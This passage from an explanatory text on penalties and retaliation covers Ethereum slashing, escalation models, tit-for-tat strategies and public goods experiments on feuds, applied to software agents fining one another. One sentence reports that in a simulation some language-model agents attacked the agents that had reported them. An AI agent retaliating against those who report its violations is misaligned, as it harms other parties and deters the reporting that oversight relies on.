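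One such mistake occurred on 10 September 2025, when Ethereum slashed 39 validators belonging to the company Ankr. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that SSV, whose software spreads a validator's work across several operators, detected the slashings at 13:17 UTC and contacted Ankr at 13:38. Ankr shut down the affected operators seven minutes later. It then confirmed that a maintenance error had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV's system, so two sets of machines were signing with the same keys.

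If each validator held 32 ETH, the whole group would have lost about 2.4 ETH under the penalties in the table. Before Electra, the immediate penalty alone would have taken 39 ETH. The low penalty for isolated offences limited the loss from an honest mistake without any inquiry into Ankr's intentions. But the validators were removed permanently, as an attacker's would have been, whereas a router restores a suppressed route once it has been stable for long enough.

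Slashing resembles a sanction meant to deter more than route flap damping does. The validator program doesn't learn from it, but the operator has money at stake and can take precautions, such as using software that won't sign a conflicting message. SSV notes that this protection weakens when someone uses the same keys elsewhere, as Ankr did. The deposit also solves two problems that often arise with fining software agents, because Ethereum can always collect the penalty and an operator can't start again under a new name without another 32 ETH.

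## Retaliation and how it spirals

Agents that punish one another directly can retaliate, whereas a slashed validator can't slash anyone in return. Each act of retaliation may provoke another, and the resulting spiral can harm a group more than the violation that started it.

### When an exchange grows

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when retaliation grows. Two agents take turns. Each returns r times the harm it perceives, and it perceives 1 + b times the harm it actually suffered. If the first act does harm h, the k-th reply does harm

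hₖ = h · [r(1 + b)]^k

If each agent tries to return r times the harm it received but overshoots by a fraction b, each reply does r(1 + b) times the harm of the one before. The exchange grows if this factor is larger than 1 and dies out if it is smaller. If b is 0.4, an agent that tries to return exactly what it received (r = 1) returns 1.4 times as much, and the eighth reply does almost fifteen times the original harm. If r is 0.7, the factor is 0.98 and the exchange shrinks very slowly. The eighth reply still does 85% of the original harm, and if the agents never stopped, their replies would add up to 49 times the original harm.

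One restrained agent can be enough to end the exchange. If the first agent returns 1.4 times the harm it received, the harm still shrinks each round as long as the second agent returns less than 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what it received. If the second agent also overestimates harm by 40%, it has to aim to return less than about half of the harm it perceives.

The best evidence for such misperception comes from an experiment on physical force. Shergill, Bays and colleagues, in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. They told participants to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither partner knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, which compounds to a roughly thirteenfold increase over eight turns.

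People made this error because they felt their own force as weaker than it was. Another 12 people, tested alone, pressed too hard when they matched a force with a finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control a motor that did the pressing. People also misjudge slights that involve no force. Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate* describes University of Chicago research which found that people repay selfishness more strongly than generosity, even when the slight is imaginary.

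A program that reads exact figures from a log has no such perceptual bias, but it can compare the wrong quantities. In the public goods game, each token spent on punishment usually removes 3 from the target. An agent that has lost 6 tokens could match that loss by spending 2 tokens to remove 6 from the punisher, or it could spend 6 tokens and remove 18. Under the second rule, the harm triples with each retaliation.

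### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

If both agents perceive harm correctly and return all of it, the factor is 1, and the exchange neither grows nor shrinks. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is an example. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In one version of the game, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns nothing.

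If agent A defects once by mistake, agent B copies the defection in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then copies B's defection, and the two take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. Each earns an average of 2.5 points per round instead of 3. The next mistake can either restore cooperation or leave both agents defecting. In the long run, all four combinations of moves occur equally often, however rare the mistakes are, and each agent's average falls to 2.25 points.

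Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by forgiving a defection with some probability q. Too much forgiveness invites abuse, so q has an upper limit. An agent that defects once against a generous player gains 2 points, because it earns 5 instead of 3. If it then cooperates again, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q and earns nothing in that round instead of 3. A single defection therefore doesn't pay if

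3(1 − q) > 2, or q < 1/3

An agent that always defects earns 5q + (1 − q) per round on average, which is less than 3 when q is below 1/2. The limit of one third is stricter, so it is the one that applies. When q is just below one third, a mistake leads to about two acts of retaliation on average, and only 4% of mistakes lead to eight or more.

Contrite tit-for-tat is a deterministic strategy in which an agent that has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it, after which both agents cooperate again. But the agent has to know that it made a mistake. If agent B wrongly believes that agent A defected, B retaliates, A sees an unprovoked defection, and both keep defecting because each considers itself the injured party. A log that both agents can read prevents this even when the log is wrong, since A can see that it recorded a defection by A and accept the retaliation.

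### How people respond to unreliable moves

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people respond when moves are sometimes reversed by mistake. They had 384 participants at Harvard play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the condition. In the main conditions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

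When the benefit was 8 points, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 66% of cases. The figure was 77% when the computer reversed one move in 16, and 42% when it reversed none. Many participants said they had assumed the first defection was an error.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies the players were using and simulated how well each strategy would do against that mix. The table shows each strategy's average points per game when one move in eight was reversed.

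| Strategy | When it defects | Benefit of 3 points | Benefit of 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for two tats | After two defections in a row | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | After every defection | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Grim | Forever after the first defection | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Always defect | Always | 3.73 | 21.04 |

Patience helped only when cooperation was valuable. With a benefit of 3 points, no cooperative strategy was stable, and the most forgiving strategy in the table did worst. With a benefit of 8, waiting for a second defection earned only 2% more than tit-for-tat, while permanent retaliation earned much less. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one repetition of the experiment, which succeeded.

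Patience can also be exploited. With a benefit of 8 points, a strategy that defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats would have earned 29.73 points, slightly more than any strategy that people used. Hardly anyone tried it, but learning agents that play thousands of games would be more likely to discover it.

### Punishing the punisher

In the prisoner's dilemma, players can retaliate only by refusing to cooperate. In the public goods game with a punishment stage, they can reduce each other's income directly, but in most early experiments the target could not respond. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage in which people could punish, only once, those who had just punished them.

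In the sessions where groups changed every round, people answered about a quarter of the 136 punishments. Fifty-five percent of the replies were as heavy as the original punishment, 13% were heavier and the rest were lighter. Average r was therefore probably well below 1, and most exchanges would have died out even without the limit of one reply.

The threat of revenge still made people less willing to punish. When targets could retaliate, contributions averaged about 5.0 tokens out of 20, compared with 3.6 when nobody could punish. (The paper reports the first figure as 3.77, but this doesn't match its results for the three sessions.) In a control session where targets could not retaliate, punishment raised contributions from 6.9 tokens to 10.4. The published study, Nikiforakis (2008), again found that people answered about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators punished free riders less,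 cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have without punishment.

A feud cannot develop if players may reply to a punishment only once. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) removed this limit in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*. Each round of their game continued for as long as people kept punishing and could afford to, and players kept the same identification number for all ten rounds, so they could also take revenge in a later round. Most people avoided feuds by punishing less. Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) point out in *I Dare You to Punish Me* that only about 7% of the groups had enough stages of punishment for a vendetta to develop. But free riders benefited from this restraint, and both cooperation and earnings fell further and further behind those of groups in which punishment could not be avenged. An earlier version of the study, *Feuds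 in the Laboratory?* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2008), found no significant difference in total earnings, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) extended the game to 30 rounds to test whether punishment would eventually pay for itself. The experiment had 120 students in 30 groups of four, with ten groups per condition. In one condition, players could punish once per round, and their identification numbers changed every round to prevent revenge. In another, players kept their numbers and could continue punishing without a fixed limit. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, as usual. The table covers the last 15 rounds.

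| Punishment | Contribution, out of 20 | Points assigned per person | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.45 | – | 22.67 |
| Once per round, no revenge | 14.76 | 0.29 | 27.69 |
| Unlimited, revenge possible | 12.53 | 0.80 | 24.34 |

Without revenge, punishment fell by about 70% from the first half of the experiment to the second, because there was less to punish. With revenge, it fell by only about a quarter, and punishment consumed 3.2 tokens per person per round, compared with 1.2 without it. Two feuding groups accounted for most of the difference. With so few groups, the difference in earnings between the two punishment conditions could be due to chance (p = 0.33). Still, the results suggest that a few long feuds, rather than widespread revenge, can cancel most of the benefit of punishment.

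Feuds were more common in the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, where 96 students played a public goods game with five punishment stages per round. In the first round, 80% of those who punished were retaliating against someone who had punished them, compared with 42% in the third round. Larger fines led to larger fines in return, although the study's estimates imply that a retaliatory fine was typically smaller than the one that provoked it. Long exchanges of punishment were most likely when the first punishment was unjustified or its reason was unclear. When the students played in pairs instead of groups, they rarely punished at all.

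A feud can also start because the two sides disagree about what the norm requires. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) gave group members different benefits from the same public good, so that equal contributions and equal earnings could both seem fair. This made punishment much more likely to start a feud, and the costs of feuding cancelled out the gains from cooperation. Software agents from different companies could easily have a similar disagreement, for instance about whether a shared quota should be divided by what each company pays or by what it needs.

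People sometimes punish others who did nothing wrong. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared public goods games in 16 participant pools around the world. In some pools, people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. Where they did, the option to punish could fail to raise cooperation at all. One possible motive for punishing high contributors is revenge for earlier punishment.

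Fear of revenge may also keep penalties from rising with the severity of the violation. In a field experiment among strangers, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016, *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field*) found that people did not punish grave violations more than minor ones, because they worried more about retaliation when the violation was graver. In contrast, Fehr and Gächter's laboratory players punished larger shortfalls more heavily, but they faced no immediate retaliation. A proportional schedule is therefore hard to maintain when victims have to enforce it themselves.

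It is unclear whether language-model agents have the same tendencies. Teo's agents almost never retaliated, but some offenders in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town attacked the agents that had reported them.

### The case for severe threats

Game theory offers an argument for threats much harsher than any reply in these experiments. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game continues after each round with probability 0.9. Each announces that it will defect for the rest of the game if the other ever defects. An agent expects 30 points if both always cooperate, but only 5 + 9 = 14 if it defects at once, so neither defects and neither has to carry out its threat.

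James Friedman showed in 1971 that threats of retaliation can sustain cooperation among sufficiently patient players. Dilip Abreu added in 1988 that if such players can sustain a pattern of cooperation at all, they can do so by threatening each deviator with the harshest punishment the others would be willing to carry out. As long as everyone sees every move correctly, these punishments never have to be carried out, so their harshness does no harm.

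Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose firms see the market price but not each other's output. A low price could result from weak demand or from a rival secretly raising its output. If the firms ignored low prices, cheating would be profitable, so they respond with a period of competition and then return to collusion. Price wars break out from time to time even though nobody has cheated.

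The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma if the agents rely on a shared record that contains errors. Suppose the record shows a cooperating agent as a defector 2% of the time and never misses a real defection. After any recorded defection, both agents defect for a fixed number of rounds and then resume cooperating. The table gives each agent's expected points over the whole game.

| Length of punishment | Does it deter? | Points, accurate record | Points, 2% errors |
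| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 round | No | – | – |
| 2 rounds | Yes | 30 | 28.7 |
| 5 rounds | Yes | 30 | 27.5 |
| Rest of the game | Yes | 30 | 24.7 |

One round of punishment is too short to deter defection. A defection gains 2 points, while a round of mutual defection loses 2 points only if the game continues, so the average loss is 1.8. Every punishment that deters defection is equally good if the record is accurate, but the shortest of them is best if the record contains errors. In that case, punishing for the rest of the game loses about four times as many points as punishing for two rounds.

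Longer punishments are still useful against larger temptations. With the same error rate, two rounds of punishment deter a defection that gains up to about 3 points, while permanent defection deters one that gains almost 13. A harsh threat makes the most sense when the temptation is large and the evidence is nearly perfect. Ethereum's signed messages provide close to that quality of evidence, except in cases of honest mistakes like Ankr's.

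### Ways to stop a spiral

The retaliation model allows a rough comparison of several remedies. Suppose one client of the data service does 5 credits of harm to another, and the two can then exchange up to eight replies. Both overestimate the harm they suffer by 40%.

| Rule for replies | Harm done by the last reply | Harm done by all replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full return | 73.8 | 241 |
| Full return, capped at 20 credits | 20 | 130 |
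| Return of 70% | 4.3 | 37 |
| Return of 50% | 0.3 | 11 |
| Full return, only one reply allowed | 7 | 7 |

A cap on the size of each reply stops the replies from growing but doesn't end the exchange. Here the replies reach the cap at the fifth turn and stay there. A limit on the number of replies does end the exchange, but the agent that replies last has no reason to hold back, so the limit works best with a cap.

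Returning less than the full harm lets the exchange die out, but it may not deter the original violation. Suppose major overuse gains an agent 20 credits and costs another agent 40. If the victim always notices, a penalty of more than 20 credits, half the harm, is enough to deter it. If the victim notices only one violation in four, Becker's condition requires a penalty of more than 80 credits, twice the harm. If both agents answered every penalty at that rate, the exchange would grow without limit. Agents that can retaliate therefore can't safely make up for poor detection with heavier penalties.

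A single authorised punisher avoids this conflict if its targets can't retaliate. The data service can charge 160 credits for major overuse because its clients can't fine it in return. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the damage feuds cause may help explain why groups often leave punishment to a few members, such as the police or the head of a department.

Having an impartial party punish also reduces retaliation, but doesn't eliminate it. *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (Munoz and Nikiforakis, 2023) compared punishment by a victim with the same punishment by an uninvolved third party. The victim's punishment was 66% more likely to provoke retaliation, probably because targets suspected the victim of wanting revenge. But many people also retaliate against third parties. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot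 interactions* (Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis, 2014) found that the threat of retaliation made third parties in a three-person game much less willing to punish. Surprisingly, this did not make selfish behaviour more common.

Even when the service imposes every fine itself, clients can take revenge on whoever reported them. The service can hide the reporter's name from the accused client but keep it on file, so that it can hold the reporter responsible for false reports. Central punishment also concentrates power, and a dishonest operator, like the one in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulations, can protect its own agents.

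Delay prevents retaliation only if new information arrives in the meantime. People may calm down while they wait, but a program that applies a fixed rule will respond the same way an hour later unless someone has corrected the record. Waiting for a second consecutive defection is one way to get more information, and like requiring a second strike before a sanction, it spares most agents flagged by mistake. However, it also lets an agent defect every other round without ever provoking retaliation.

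A delay can also help an agent take revenge. In the last two rounds of Fehl and colleagues' game, about ten of the 96 players spent heavily on punishment in the fifth and final stage, when nobody could retaliate. Much of this was revenge for fines from several stages earlier. A platform that lets agents fine one another should therefore hide from them which opportunity to punish will be the last.
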